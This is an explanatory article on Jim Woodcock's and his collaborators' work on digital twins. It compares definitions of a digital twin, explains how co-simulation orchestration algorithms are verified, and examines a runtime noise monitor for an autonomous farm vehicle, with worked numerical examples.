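# Jim Woodcock on digital twins and their verification

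## What a digital twin is and what would make it trustworthy

A digital twin is software that mirrors a particular physical system, uses that system's data to stay up to date, and may influence what the system does. Engineers have built or proposed twins for farm robots, ships, power grids and the devices that preserve donor organs in transit. They hope to catch faults early, plan maintenance, and test changes on the twin before making them to the real equipment.

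Jim Woodcock came to digital twins from formal methods, the part of software engineering that uses mathematics to specify systems and prove that they meet their specifications. According to his University of York staff profile, *Professor Jim Woodcock*, he has worked in the field for over 40 years, holds chairs in software engineering at York and in digital twins at Aarhus University in Denmark, and edits the journal *Research Directions: Cyber-Physical Systems*. He previously worked on verifying the Mondex smart card for NatWest Bank. Most of the difficulty with digital twins arises because a machine with wheels or heaters, unlike a smart card, is affected by friction and the weather as well as by its program. Woodcock has written almost all his work on digital twins with co-authors, chiefly Peter Gorm Larsen and Cláudio Gomes at Aarhus and John Fitzgerald at Newcastle.

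A digital twin is software that mirrors a real machine, which is called its "physical twin". These machines are cyber-physical systems, meaning that software controls their physical parts. In their 2021 paper *Uncertainty quantification and runtime monitoring using environment-aware digital twins*, Woodcock, Gomes and colleagues divide such a system into a digital component, the physical asset it controls, and the environment around them. They put as much weight on modelling the environment as on the other two, because the environment affects both.

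Different specialists model different parts of a machine with different tools. One may describe a vehicle's motion with differential equations while another writes the steering controller as a program. Co-simulation runs the simulators for those parts together and has them exchange values at set times. The coupling can introduce errors, which verified co-simulation aims to address. Engineers typically use such coupled models only while designing the machine. Woodcock and colleagues describe keeping them in use afterwards, with sensor readings and control signals streaming from the working machine into the co-simulation, which predicts how the machine should be behaving. A gap between prediction and reading may mean that something is wrong with the machine or that the prediction was inaccurate.

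There are two ways to check such a system. A runtime monitor is a program that checks a stated property while the system operates, such as whether a vehicle stays within a given distance of the middle of the road. Formal verification uses mathematics to establish that every behaviour of a model satisfies the property. Ordinary simulation is weaker because it follows one course of events at a time and computes it approximately. In *Formally Verified Self-adaptation of an Incubator Digital Twin*, Wright, Gomes and Woodcock (2022) point out that approximate results cannot prove a property, since they can be unreliable for sensitive or chaotic systems. They consider it a larger limitation in practice that these methods cannot represent uncertainty, so a reassuring result may not hold if there is noise or the twin does not match the machine.

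A formal proof about the model, though, applies to the machine only so far as the model resembles the machine. No theorem establishes that resemblance, so somebody has to measure it.

### Three definitions and a multiplication

Woodcock has co-signed at least three definitions of a digital twin, and they do not pick out the same things.

The 2021 paper defines the twin by its function, as "the system that ensures the correct functioning of the system", where the second system is the physical twin, and leaves open what the software contains. A year later, Wright and colleagues call the twin a "computational replica" of a cyber-physical system. They build it from models of the hardware, the control software and the physical environment, and keep it up to date by monitoring the machine and updating the state of those models. Larsen, Fitzgerald and Woodcock (2023), in *How do we engineer trustworthy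 digital twins?*, also describe a replica. They say it differs from a traditional model because flows of data and control couple it to the real system and have to stay current as that system evolves. Their twin can influence or even control the machine but is "not a substitute" for it. Its value comes from analysis or visualisation that helps people decide on maintenance, redesign or the response to an accident.

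The best-known way to distinguish digital twins from digital models and digital shadows comes from a 2018 review of the manufacturing literature by Kritzinger and colleagues, who classify them by how data move. In a digital model, people transfer data by hand in both directions. In a digital shadow, data flow automatically from the physical object to the digital one, but not back. In a digital twin, data flow automatically in both directions. *From Digital Twins to Digital Twin Prototypes* (2024) repeats the three levels and notes that researchers still have no agreed definition.

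The scheme does not cover how good the model is or what it is for. Woodcock's 2021 and 2022 papers both cite Kritzinger's review, but for the looser idea that a twin can check whether the machine conforms to its models and can perhaps intervene when it does not. In Kritzinger's terms, software that only monitors the machine is a digital shadow rather than a twin.

The 2021 paper contains a small example that makes a good test of all this. Suppose someone wants to monitor the torque on the wheels of an electric farm vehicle. The twin reads the current drawn by each wheel's motor and multiplies it by a torque constant:

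torque = torque constant × motor current

With a made-up constant of 0.5 newton-metres per ampere and a reading of 20 amperes, the program calculates a torque of 10 newton-metres. This is not a simulation, because the program solves no equation of motion, stores nothing between readings, and makes no predictions.

Woodcock and colleagues nevertheless present this torque calculation as a digital twin. It fits the functional definition only if something also compares the torque with a limit and responds, since calculating the torque does not by itself ensure that the machine functions correctly. The paper lists responses, any of which would arguably be enough: switching the machine to a fail-safe mode, alerting an operator, recalibrating the twin, calling for maintenance, or running further simulations to find the cause.

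It is much harder to call one equation about one component a replica of a vehicle. Yet Wright and colleagues also say that engineers can implement the twin of a simple system directly from sensor data, so they would probably count the torque monitor too, and their definition is looser than its wording suggests. Under the 2023 wording, the monitor plainly has the data flow, but whether it has the control flow depends on the response chosen. Kritzinger's scheme gives the oddest result, because the same multiplication makes a digital twin if the monitor cuts the power itself and a digital shadow if it flashes a warning at the driver. An outside definition, in the National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024), is stricter about content. This report by a United States expert committee requires a twin to mimic the "structure, context, and behavior"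 of its system, and a single product of two numbers captures little of these.

So the functional definition seems too broad, because taken literally it would also cover an ordinary controller or a fuse. *Digital Twin Tutorial*, a 2025 text by Gomes, Kristensen and colleagues that Woodcock did not co-write, would exclude controllers by requiring that the physical twin still operate when its digital twin is absent. This requirement is slightly at odds with the idea that a digital twin "ensures" correct functioning. One way to reconcile the two is to say that the machine keeps running without its twin, but nobody is then checking that it runs properly.

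Gomes and Wright, who wrote the 2022 paper with a third author, also wrote the tutorial, in which they move away from the idea of a replica. They say the popular definition of a twin as a digital representation is closer to a definition of a model. Instead, they adopt Fuller and colleagues' definition, in which a change to either the physical or the digital object automatically changes the other, and describe the twin by the services it provides: visualisation, monitoring, predictive maintenance, fault diagnosis, decision making and reconfiguration. This description is closer to the functional wording of 2021, with the two-way flow added.

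Fuller's survey is one of several that the group relies on for its vocabulary. The 2023 piece lists about fifteen surveys and related papers on definitions and challenges, including Kritzinger's, but discusses none of them in the text. Another survey that Woodcock and his co-authors cite is Sharma and colleagues' "Digital twins: State of the art theory and practice, challenges, and open research questions". They use these surveys as pointers to the literature and have not tried to reconcile them, which may be why they never compare their own three definitions with one another.

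### What there is to verify

The choice of definition matters because it changes what an engineer has to check.

If the twin is a replica, checking the twin means checking its model. Gomes and colleagues call a model valid when a virtual experiment on it has the same outcome as the real experiment on the machine, and they break validity into four qualities. A model is verifiable if someone can determine whether it satisfies each property of interest. It is substitutable if, roughly, it satisfies each of those properties exactly when the machine does. It is relevant if it covers the situations the machine will encounter. Its fidelity is how closely its behaviour matches the machine's under comparable conditions. They rank fidelity last in importance and accept low fidelity in non-critical uses, where it saves computing resources.

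The torque monitor shows why fidelity need not come first. Its model is trivial to verify, but the constant may be wrong, or torque may not stay proportional to current in every condition the vehicle meets. If the constant is ten per cent too high, every torque figure will also be ten per cent too high, even if the program is correct. Calibration, which means adjusting a model's parameters until its output fits measurements, is therefore part of the evidence for the twin.

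If the coupling is what makes a twin, then the data link needs checking as well. Woodcock and colleagues give four reasons why a twin's values may differ from those observed on the machine. One is that the models are incomplete. The other three would remain even with a perfect model: sensor data arrive as delayed, separate samples; sensors and actuators are noisy and inaccurate; and the twin itself takes time to compute.

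Huang, Topcu and colleagues, who are outside the group, treat the link itself as something to prove properties about. In *Formal Verification of Digital Twins with the Temporal Logic of Actions*, they turn a probabilistic model of a twin into a finite state machine, which lists the possible states and the permitted steps between them. They explicitly include uncertain communication in it, and one case they consider is a first message that arrives after the second. For a torque monitor, two swapped readings would make a falling torque look like a rising one, even if the constant and the arithmetic were correct.

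Under the functional definition, trusting a twin requires evidence about its effect on the machine. Wright and colleagues write that because the digital twin changes how the physical twin behaves, it is crucial to verify formally that the changes are safe. They add that certified equipment must be recertified after each reconfiguration, which involves long downtimes and keeps self-adaptation (a system changing its own settings in response to new conditions) out of practical use. They hope formal methods could speed up recertification, and they try the idea on an incubator, a heated box with a digital controller.

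A digital twin can have unwanted effects on a machine, as when a monitor puts a tractor into fail-safe mode at every noisy spike. Woodcock and colleagues ask how anyone can know, from noisy samples, whether an apparent violation of a safety property is a false alarm, or whether an apparently safe reading is really safe.

Checking the effect generally means checking the model and the link as well. To predict what a change will do, an engineer runs the model from the machine's present state, which the link supplies. The 2021 definition therefore admits the simplest software of the three but, taken seriously, requires the most evidence about it.

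### From open questions to a research agenda

The worry about evidence predates the 2023 paper. ISoLA, a symposium series on the practical use of formal methods, has run a track on the engineering of digital twins, and Woodcock co-wrote two of the track's introductions. In the earlier one, *Engineering of Digital Twins for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Fitzgerald, Larsen and colleagues (2021) list the benefits people claim for twins, such as a shorter time to market, fault detection and more autonomy, and concede there is "considerable hype". They then ask what foundations a dependable twin needs, which concepts its requirements must capture, when a twin is "good enough", and when building one is worth the trouble.

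They also sketch a "learning digital twin", which would combine the descriptive models engineers write during design with inductive models derived from data from the machine's operation. But they warn that streaming a machine's data into its design models and looking for discrepancies will not make the twin's predictions dependable, because many other factors affect how the two interact.

A year later, in a second *Engineering of Digital Twins for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Fitzgerald, Gorm Larsen and colleagues (2022) repeat the four questions almost unchanged, presumably because nobody had settled them. But they give the twin a larger role. In 2021 it could "in principle" inform decisions, and now it can either make decisions about updates to the system or provide input to the people who make them. The full text opens the digital twin part of Margaria and Steffen's *Leveraging Applications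 of Formal Methods, Verification and Validation* (2022). Its discussion of the paper by Wright and colleagues begins "If one dares to take the human operator out of the loop", which shows some unease about this larger role. Fitzgerald and colleagues call for a discipline of digital twin engineering and note that the channel between the twins gives attackers a new way in. They also accept that some twins may be impossible. For example, organs from different donors may behave too unpredictably for a twin of a preservation device to work.

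The 2023 paper, which is two pages long and reports no results, presents these concerns as a research question. The journal is organised around such questions, and other researchers submit answers to them. The paper mainly calls for evidence that adds to confidence that a twin is "fit for purpose", so trust depends on what the twin is used for. The torque monitor might be fit to warn of an overloaded motor but useless for planning a route across a field, and evidence for the first use would not support the second.

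The challenges that Larsen and colleagues name include the familiar ones of delay, noise, and fidelity to the machine. Fidelity is hard to maintain because parts wear, owners modify the machine, and its surroundings change, so a model that matched last year may not match now. A twin may also hold several models of the same machine at different levels of detail, and Larsen and colleagues want methods to keep them consistent and to choose the best one automatically for a given analysis. They also ask how to determine when a machine may act autonomously and when it should rely on a human decision. The definitions do not settle that question, and the answer surely depends on how good the evidence is.

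Composing digital twins raises a different problem. Operators may want to join the twins of separate machines into a twin of a system-of-systems, a group of independently built systems that work together. Each twin could be adequate alone but rest on assumptions that conflict with another's, so evidence about each twin would not be enough to show that the combined twin is adequate. *A System-of-Systems Case Study for the Verification of Composed Digital Twins* (2026) addresses this problem with a case study, which is the other thing called for in the 2023 paper.

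Larsen and colleagues want public case studies to serve as benchmarks for measuring the field's progress. They propose to start with the incubator, which they describe as a "hello world" example, after the first program that beginners write in a new language. The incubator is well suited to comparing methods because its physics is simple and easy to follow, but that simplicity also makes success on it weak evidence about a fleet of vehicles or a hospital device. Larsen and colleagues call for a scientific event to discuss how to establish more complex cases.

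Woodcock and nine co-authors, some of them from industry, later surveyed open problems in *Future Directions and Challenges* (Larsen, Fitzgerald et al., 2024), the closing chapter of Fitzgerald, Gomes and Larsen's *The Engineering of Digital Twins*. The chapter covers the foundations of digital twin engineering, platforms, greater autonomy, composition and new applications. Foundations take up the most space, about six of its 24 pages.

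His close collaborators have since taken the subject directly to the formal methods community. *Digital Twins* (Fitzgerald, Gomes and colleagues, 2026), a briefing for formalists that Woodcock did not co-author, accompanied a tutorial at the FM 2026 conference in Tokyo in May. It presents digital twins as an opportunity for people who prove things about systems to verify models that evolve under uncertainty, integrate models of different kinds, and compose systems that have twins. All three were already concerns of the 2023 paper.

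## Coupling simulations and checking the coupling

A twin often needs several models because control software changes state at separate moments, as when a command arrives or a timer runs out, while the physical parts change continuously. Larsen, Fitzgerald, Woodcock and colleagues argue that engineers should keep each kind of model in its own notation and couple the models by co-simulation. Co-simulation also lets a parts supplier give a customer a working simulator without revealing the model inside it.

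Much of the group's technology for this comes from the INTO-CPS project. The project ran from January 2015 to December 2017 with about €8 million from the European Union, according to *INTO-CPS*, a project page from the industry association ARTEMIS-IA. *Integrated tool chain for model-based design of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016), by Larsen, Fitzgerald, Woodcock and eight others, describes the project's goal as a connected set of tools for engineers from different disciplines who design one system together.

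The work on twins came later, in a project Larsen led at Aarhus from 2019 to 2024 to reuse such models after deployment. Aarhus University's *DiT4CPS* contrasts this plan with using machine learning to build new models from data. The plan required Maestro, the INTO-CPS program that runs co-simulations, to accept live measurements from the machine. *Digital Twins for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Larsen, Boudjadar and colleagues, 2022), which Woodcock co-wrote, describes the same way of turning engineering models into calibrated twins.

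Reuse makes errors in the coupling more serious. During design, such an error gives a wrong prediction about an unbuilt machine, but once the machine is running, the same error looks like a fault in the machine. *Digital Twins for Cyber-Physical Systems*, from the project's funder, the Poul Due Jensen Foundation, asks whether anyone can trust co-simulation results enough to declare the real system faulty.

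### One step of a co-simulation

The Functional Mock-up Interface (FMI) is an industry standard for connecting simulators. Each model goes into a wrapper, a Functional Mock-up Unit, which offers a fixed set of functions to the outside and hides everything else. Cavalcanti, Woodcock and Amálio (2016), in *Behavioural Models for FMI Co-simulations*, describe these units as passive: they do nothing until an orchestration algorithm calls them. The standard specifies the functions but leaves the algorithm to whoever builds the co-simulation. A typical step goes like this:

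1. **Get.** The algorithm reads the outputs of every unit.
2. **Set.** It copies each output to the inputs connected to it.
3. **Advance.** It tells every unit to simulate up to the next communication point, perhaps 0.1 seconds later. Each unit works alone until then and has to assume something about how its inputs change in the meantime.
4. **Accept or reject.** Some units estimate their own error and may stop early, say at 0.06 seconds. The algorithm then restores the saved state of all the units and tries again with the shorter step, until they all reach the same time.

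This order does not suit every set of units. Simon Thrane Hansen, Cláudio Gomes, Maurizio Palmieri, Casper Thule, Jaco van de Pol and Woodcock demonstrate this with an example of two connected units in *Verification of Co-Simulation Algorithms Subject to Algebraic Loops and Adaptive Steps* (2021). They give three algorithms that make the same six calls in different orders. All three conform to the FMI standard, but only one is correct.

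The difference lies in which value each input is designed to take. A "delayed" input takes the value from the start of the step. A "reactive" input takes the value from the end of the step, so the unit that supplies it has to advance first. Both incorrect algorithms advance the two units before passing any values between them, which leaves the reactive input with an old value.

### When two units need each other's answer

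Sometimes no order works, because each unit needs the other's current output. This is an algebraic loop. Suppose the two outputs must satisfy

y1 = 0.5 y2 + 1 and y2 = 0.5 y1

Substituting the second equation into the first gives y1 = 0.25 y1 + 1, so the consistent answer is y1 = 4/3 and y2 = 2/3. An orchestration algorithm cannot do this algebra, because the equations are hidden inside the units. It can only guess a value, pass it round, and see what comes back. Starting from y2 = 0:

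| Pass | y1 | y2 | Shortfall in y1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.625 | 0.083 |
| 3 | 1.3125 | 0.6563 | 0.021 |
| 4 | 1.3281 | 0.6641 | 0.005 |

Each pass removes three quarters of the remaining error. An algorithm that makes only one pass reports a y1 that is 25 per cent too low, even though both units have computed their own equations correctly. The survey *Co-simulation* (2017) warns that ignoring an algebraic loop can make the error prohibitively large, and notes that methods without correction are the fastest and the least accurate. It adds that with sealed units the algorithm cannot even detect a loop unless someone declares which outputs depend on which inputs.

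In practice the algorithm repeats the passes until the values change by no more than a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.1, it would stop here after the third pass.

### Proving that an orchestration algorithm is correct

Woodcock's work on checking these algorithms goes back to the 2016 paper, which INTO-CPS funded. In it, Cavalcanti and colleagues set out to give the first formal account of how FMI co-simulations behave. They used Circus, a notation for processes that hold data and communicate over channels. They represented each FMI function as a channel, so a run of a co-simulation is a sequence of events such as "get this output" or "advance this unit". One general process describes all the sequences that the standard permits, and an algorithm is valid if it can produce only those sequences.

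To automate the check, Cavalcanti and colleagues translated simplified versions of these models for FDR3, a model checker, which explores every possible behaviour of a finite model. They examined three algorithms. One uses a fixed step, a second varies the step according to how fast the outputs are changing, as the simulation tool Simulink can, and a third saves the units' states so that it can go back when a step is too long. All three are valid, terminate and behave deterministically.

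The example algorithm in the FMI standard failed the check. It does not handle fatal errors, and FDR3 found a run in which the algorithm calls the function that creates a unit, receives a fatal error, and then calls the function again, which the standard forbids. This is good evidence that the method is useful, since many people had presumably read the example carefully.

The 2016 models have limits that matter for twins. Time advances in whole numbers, and the connections between units cannot form a cycle, which excludes algebraic loops. The complete model was also too large for FDR3, so Cavalcanti and colleagues had to check its components separately.

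Hansen and colleagues removed the restriction on loops and also dealt with units that reject steps. They reduce a unit to its state, its inputs and outputs, and three functions: get, set and step. Each function has a rule that must hold before the algorithm calls it:

- Before getting an output, the algorithm must have updated every input that directly affects this output.
- When the algorithm sets an input, the value must come from the right time: the start of the step for a delayed input, the end for a reactive one.
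- Before advancing a unit, the algorithm must have set all its inputs in this way.

An algorithm is correct if every call obeys its rule and the step moves every unit and every exchanged value from time t to time t + H, where H is the step size. Hansen and colleagues built a tool that translates an algorithm and a description of the connected units into a model for UPPAAL, a model checker for timed systems. The model deadlocks if a call breaks its rule, so UPPAAL checks that no deadlock can occur and that the run always reaches its end, which also excludes endless loops. The rules stay the same throughout a simulation, so a proof for one step extends to all later steps by induction.

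Loops and rejected steps complicate this because the algorithm's early attempts use guesses and are expected to break the rules. The tool switches the rules off while the algorithm searches for stable values or a step size that all the units accept. It then restores the earlier state, switches the rules back on, and repeats the successful attempt. If the algorithm exceeds a set number of attempts, the tool declares it incorrect.

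Hansen and colleagues applied the tool to an industrial scenario from Boeing with four units and eight connections, and to abstract scenarios with several algebraic loops, more than 50 units and over 100 connections. They also tested it on what they believed were the most common programming mistakes. In one abstract scenario, an algebraic loop among three units sits inside a search for an acceptable step. The algorithm for this scenario is too intricate to check by eye, but the tool checks it in a few seconds. They used the tool to find errors in their own drafts of the algorithm, which is modest but convincing evidence that the tool is useful. When an algorithm is incorrect, the tool animates the run that leads to the violation.

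Woodcock was not involved in the later work. In *Verification and synthesis of co-simulation algorithms subject to algebraic loops*, Hansen, Thule and colleagues (2022) added a way to construct the algorithms automatically. At York, Zeyda, Foster and Cavalcanti encoded FMI in a theorem prover and applied the encoding to a railway case, though Hansen and colleagues note that this approach does not cover loops or rejected steps.

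### What a correct orchestration leaves open

These proofs show that the orchestration is correct, meaning that values pass between the units in an acceptable order and the units advance together. They do not show that the co-simulation's numerical solution is accurate or that the model matches the machine.

A small change to the algebraic loop shows why correct orchestration does not guarantee accuracy. If both factors of 0.5 become 2, the loop is y1 = 2 y2 + 1 and y2 = 2 y1. These equations still have a solution, y1 = −1/3 and y2 = −2/3, but repeated passes from y2 = 0 give y1 = 1, then 5, then 21, and never approach it. The connections between the units and the timestamps of the calls are unchanged. The UPPAAL model includes only the timestamps and a status for each value, so the same algorithm should pass the check for both loops. Hansen and colleagues say that their model leaves out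 the numerical side of finding stable values.

Accuracy is also difficult when there is no loop. Hansen and colleagues used a step of 0.1 to simulate two masses joined by springs and dampers, a system with an exact solution for comparison. Even the correct algorithm departed from the exact solution, because each unit has to approximate its inputs between communication points. They then deliberately ran the wrong algorithm. This added a clear further error in most of the results, but made much less difference for some parameters and starting conditions. An engineer who sees only the output may therefore be unable to tell a programming mistake from the ordinary error of taking finite steps. The tutorial *Co-simulation of Continuous Systems* (2018) likewise says that the combination of parameters makes accuracy hard to judge.

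Suppose the algorithm solves the original loop exactly and gives 4/3, but in the real machine the second relation is y2 = 0.6 y1. The true value of y1 would be about 1.43, so the twin's value would be about 7 per cent too low. Improving the orchestration or the step size would not remove this error, because it comes from the model.

Agreement between a twin and its machine does not show that the orchestration algorithm is correct either, because a fault in the algorithm may have little effect under current conditions. A proof about orchestration is therefore mainly useful for diagnosis. When prediction and measurement disagree, the proof rules out one cause that is otherwise very hard to find. The engineer can then consider numerical error, the model, the data link and the machine.

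### Robot twins and composed twins

Two of Woodcock's regular co-authors, Ana Cavalcanti and Peter Gorm Larsen, have since worked with others on making digital twins of robots easier to build. *A model-based approach for co-simulation-driven digital twins in robotics* (Gil, Badyal and colleagues, 2026) gives a 13-step method based on RoboSim, a graphical notation for robots. The engineer draws the control software as a state machine and the robot's body as a block diagram, then specifies how the sensors and motors provide what the software needs. RoboSim generates the software's code, which the engineer wraps as an FMI unit.

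Gil and colleagues tried the method on one of the two robot arms in a manufacturing cell in Denmark. Because the same control code ran with the real arm and the simulated one, they conclude that the control software cannot be the cause of any difference between them. They trace the remaining differences to the arm's starting position, the simulated dynamics of its joints, and delays in the network and computation. Their conclusion about the software is right, but comparing the arms would miss a bug in the shared code, because it would affect both equally.

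Their experiment also shows that the coupling delays commands. A command passes through three units in turn and takes one step to get through each, so with a step of 0.5 seconds, a command sent at 1.0 seconds reached the arm at 2.5 seconds. A step of 0.1 seconds reduces the delay to 0.3 seconds, but shorter steps worsened the synchronisation with the live message channel, which could not keep up with the running system.

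Gil and colleagues report that the method covers 60 per cent of the "Digital Twinning spectrum". The figure is 21 points out of 35 on two published lists of criteria for digital twin frameworks, one of which Gil and Larsen helped to write. The authors scored the method themselves and acknowledge that this may introduce bias. The score measures features such as reusability and security (for which they gave themselves zero), not how closely the twin follows the arm. They based the full marks for verification on the tools that RoboSim provides rather than on a proof about this particular twin.

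Verification is less developed when several twins work together, the problem of composition that the 2023 paper raised. Khedr and Fitzgerald (2025), in *The Composition of Digital Twins for Systems-of-Systems*, reviewed 21 studies published between 2022 and 2024. Eleven of them join their twins through a central orchestrator, so the questions about orchestration apply again on a larger scale. Only five use a method that the reviewers class as formal, while eight rely on testing in simulated scenarios. Nine address whether the integrated parts work together.

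Khedr and Fitzgerald, now with Mengwei Xu and Larsen, followed this with the greenhouse study, *A System-of-Systems Case Study for the Verification of Composed Digital Twins*. Each plant pot has a twin that predicts soil moisture and recommends when to water. All the twins use a shared model of temperature, humidity and light, and a coordinating twin is meant to divide the water between the pots. The team wrote the individual models in VDM-RT, a formal language for real-time systems, and exported them as FMI units. They turned general qualities into properties that a tool or an experiment can check. For example, moisture must stay between 0 and 100 per cent, and predicted moisture within a set distance of the measured value.

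For the main pot model, the tools generated 49 proof obligations, which are statements that must hold for the model to be sound. Nearly half remained unchecked because they involve values that arrive through FMI ports while the system runs, and the verifier has no information about those values. The proofs therefore don't cover the coupling. The models have also run only in simulation, without a physical greenhouse.

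The team has not yet formalised the coordinating twin or verified any property of the twins in combination. They warn that errors may grow when twins interact. If each of 100 twins overestimates its pot's needs by a tenth of a litre, every one may be within its tolerance while the coordinator's total is ten litres too high. Each pot twin also depends on the accuracy of the shared environment model, but this assumption has not yet been stated. The team wants to write such assumptions as contracts, so that a proof about one twin can rely on what has been established about the others.

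## How much mismatch a twin should tolerate

A twin's predictions never agree exactly with the sensor readings, even when the machine is healthy. In their 2021 paper, Woodcock and colleagues ask how large the discrepancies can become before an engineer should judge that the machine no longer behaves as intended. They adapt the question from the statistician George Box, who said that all models are wrong and asked how wrong they must be "to not be useful". They say there is no general answer, because it depends on the machine, the detail of its models and the properties that matter, so they offer a method for working it out case by case and try it on an agricultural vehicle.

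The paper lists four sources of discrepancy: delayed and separate samples, noise, incomplete models and processing time. The vehicle study covers the first two. It leaves out processing time, and it cannot test for an incomplete model because its data come from the model itself.

Woodcock and colleagues include a model of sensor noise in their model of the environment. The noise in a GPS reading depends partly on conditions outside the vehicle, and it can change while the control program and the vehicle stay the same. The twin therefore needs an explicit assumption about noise, and something has to check that assumption during operation.

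### A vehicle that should drive in a straight line

The equations treat the vehicle as a bicycle, with one steering angle for both front wheels. The point (x, y) is the middle of the rear axle, θ is the heading, δ is the steering angle, v is the speed and L is the distance between the axles. Then:

- x changes at the rate v cos θ
- y changes at the rate v sin θ
- θ changes at the rate (v / L) tan δ

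The equations for x and y split the speed into its forward and sideways parts. The equation for θ comes from the geometry of turning. With its wheels at angle δ, the vehicle follows a circle of radius L / tan δ, and it turns faster on a tighter circle.

These equations describe motion without forces, so they omit friction, but the paper's main example of why monitoring is necessary is a change in friction. Wear or unusual temperatures can make the wheels' speed controllers perform badly, and route plans that assume good control then become unreliable. An operator could lubricate the joints, re-tune the controllers or recalibrate the model, though recalibration would invalidate all the earlier route plans. The study does not test whether its method would detect this fault.

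The controller tries to keep the vehicle on the line y = 0 at 1 metre per second. It reads the sensors every 0.1 seconds and holds its command until the next reading. Without noise, the steering rule is

δ = −(kt θ + kp y)

where kt and kp are adjustable gains. If the result exceeds the maximum steering angle, the controller uses the maximum. With noise, the rule becomes

δ = −(kt (θ + εθ) + kp (y + εy)) + εδ

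and the speed becomes 1 + εv. Each ε is a random error in the quantity named beside it.

In one control decision with made-up values, both gains are 1, the heading is 0.05 and the offset from the line is 0.08. Without noise, the command is −(0.05 + 0.08) = −0.13. With noise of 0.1 in the heading, −0.05 in the offset and 0.01 in the steering, the command becomes −(0.15 + 0.03) + 0.01 = −0.17, if this is within the steering limit. The vehicle then steers about 30 per cent harder than it should for a tenth of a second, until the controller decides again with new errors.

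### Counting violations

The safety property is that y must always stay below a limit, such as half the width of the road. Woodcock and colleagues check only one side of the line, since the analysis is analogous for the other. A violation event is an interval during which the vehicle is at or beyond the limit. Its peak is the furthest the vehicle goes beyond the limit, and its duration is the length of the interval. If the limit is 0.1 metres and the vehicle is beyond it from 4.0 to 4.6 seconds, reaching 0.13 metres, the peak is 0.03 metres and the duration is 0.6 seconds.

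Woodcock and colleagues used the Monte Carlo method, which runs a simulation many times with fresh random values, to find out what violations to expect. They ran 10,000 co-simulations with steps of 0.1 seconds and a limit of 0.1. They drew the errors from normal distributions with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 for heading, position and speed, and 0.01 for steering.

They recorded the largest peak and the longest duration in each run, because violations in the same run are not independent and treating them as if they were would exaggerate the amount of evidence. After a violation, the controller steers back towards the line, and it steers harder the further away the vehicle is. Fewer noise values can then cause another violation, until the vehicle nears the line and the correction weakens. The chance of a violation therefore depends on what happened just before it. Noise is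 drawn separately for each run, so violations in one run don't affect those in another.

The largest peak also tends to grow with the length of the run, because there are more chances for a bad one. A monitor that uses these statistics should therefore compare them with stretches of real driving about as long as the run.

### Two alerts with different meanings

The runtime monitor repeats these steps as the vehicle drives:

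1. Compute a moving average of each sensor and actuator signal.
2. Compute a moving standard deviation of each signal, as an estimate of its noise.
3. Compare these deviations with the ones in the simulations.
4. If they are too different, alert the user that the simulations used the wrong assumptions and need repeating.
5. Measure how safe the vehicle is, for example how long and how far it exceeds the limit.
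6. If these measurements do not match the simulated violations, alert the user that the system is unsafe.

The alert in step 4 is about the evidence and is not a verdict on safety. A new GPS receiver with half the noise could trigger it, even though the vehicle would be safer than before. The review *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) supports this distinction. It argues that a detected change in the data should prompt a wider validation, but does not by itself make a model inadequate for its task.

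The alert in step 6 is about the vehicle, but it does not sound at every violation. Some simulated runs cross the limit, so the monitor allows real violations of similar size and length. This is reasonable if the limit marks a strip of crop that the vehicle should preferably avoid. If it marks the edge of a ditch, somebody has to decide beforehand that the simulated violations are acceptable, because the monitor cannot establish that.

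Woodcock and colleagues also leave open how different is "too different" in step 4. Mertens and Denil (2025), in *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins*, faced a similar problem with a small laboratory crane that moves containers. Their method compares several measures of mismatch with acceptable values, and recalibrates the model when the mismatch is too large. Because the measures are hard to interpret on their own, Mertens and Denil propose examining how much each one changes in response to faults of different sizes. This gives an engineer some basis for choosing a threshold, but only for foreseen faults.

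### A better GPS or a better steering motor

The same simulations can help with design. Suppose the owner can afford either a better GPS receiver or a better steering servomotor. Woodcock and colleagues repeated the analysis with each option's noise values, and the GPS receiver reduced both the mean and the standard deviation of the violations more than the servomotor did. They suggest engineers could also use the method to calculate how accurate the GPS must be to keep the probability of a violation below a chosen figure.

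The assumptions largely determine the result of this comparison. With both gains at 1, the three errors in the steering command combine to a standard deviation of about 0.142. A perfect motor would reduce this only to 0.141, while perfect position readings would reduce it to 0.10. Improving the motor could hardly have helped more than improving the GPS, because the motor's noise was assumed to be a tenth of the GPS noise. The simulations are still useful for converting these figures into distances and times beyond the limit. They would be more useful if the two noise sources were similar in size, or if one affected the vehicle in a less obvious way.

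### What the monitor could miss

Woodcock and colleagues describe their data as simulated but representative of the real system. The study therefore shows how to build the monitor, but not how often it would give false alarms or miss faults in a field.

A simulation includes the vehicle's true path, but a real monitor has only readings. The assumed position noise is as large as the limit, so even if the vehicle is exactly on the line, a single reading has about a 16 per cent chance of falling beyond the limit. Averaging ten readings would reduce the noise to about 0.03 metres but would also flatten short peaks. Woodcock and colleagues do not specify which signal the monitor should use to measure violations.

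The moving standard deviation has a similar problem because it includes the vehicle's movement. With a heading of 0.3, the vehicle moves sideways by about 0.03 metres between readings. Over ten readings, this movement alone would raise the measured deviation from 0.10 to about 0.13. Subtracting the twin's prediction from each reading should remove most of the effect.

Even a perfect match between standard deviations can hide three kinds of change:

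- **Bias.** Suppose every GPS reading is 0.2 metres too low. The spread of the readings is unchanged. The controller steers until the reading is near zero, which puts the vehicle 0.2 metres from the line and permanently beyond the limit. The readings look normal, so neither alert sounds.
- **Correlation.** The simulations draw a new error every 0.1 seconds, so the errors largely cancel out. Errors that persist for several seconds can have the same standard deviation over a long period, but they push the vehicle the same way for longer.
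- **Shape.** A sensor that is exact 99 per cent of the time and wrong by 1 metre otherwise also has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. Under the assumed normal distribution, an error of 1 metre would practically never happen.

In *Alignment Monitoring*, Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues (2025) compare whole distributions. Their monitor scores the model's predicted probabilities for the next state against the state that actually occurs. A model gets the best expected score only if its probabilities are right, so an error in either the mean or the spread worsens the expected score. The monitor also calculates bounds on the average score that hold at all times with high probability.

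They tested it on eight benchmark models that move between states with fixed probabilities. When they inverted the probabilities, the monitor distinguished the corrupted model from the true one after about 30 to 50 observations on average. With milder corruption, it reached no decision within 1,000 steps in three of the eight cases. The method assumes that the monitor can observe the system's full state, so it would not reveal the biased GPS either, and detecting that bias would take a second source of position data.

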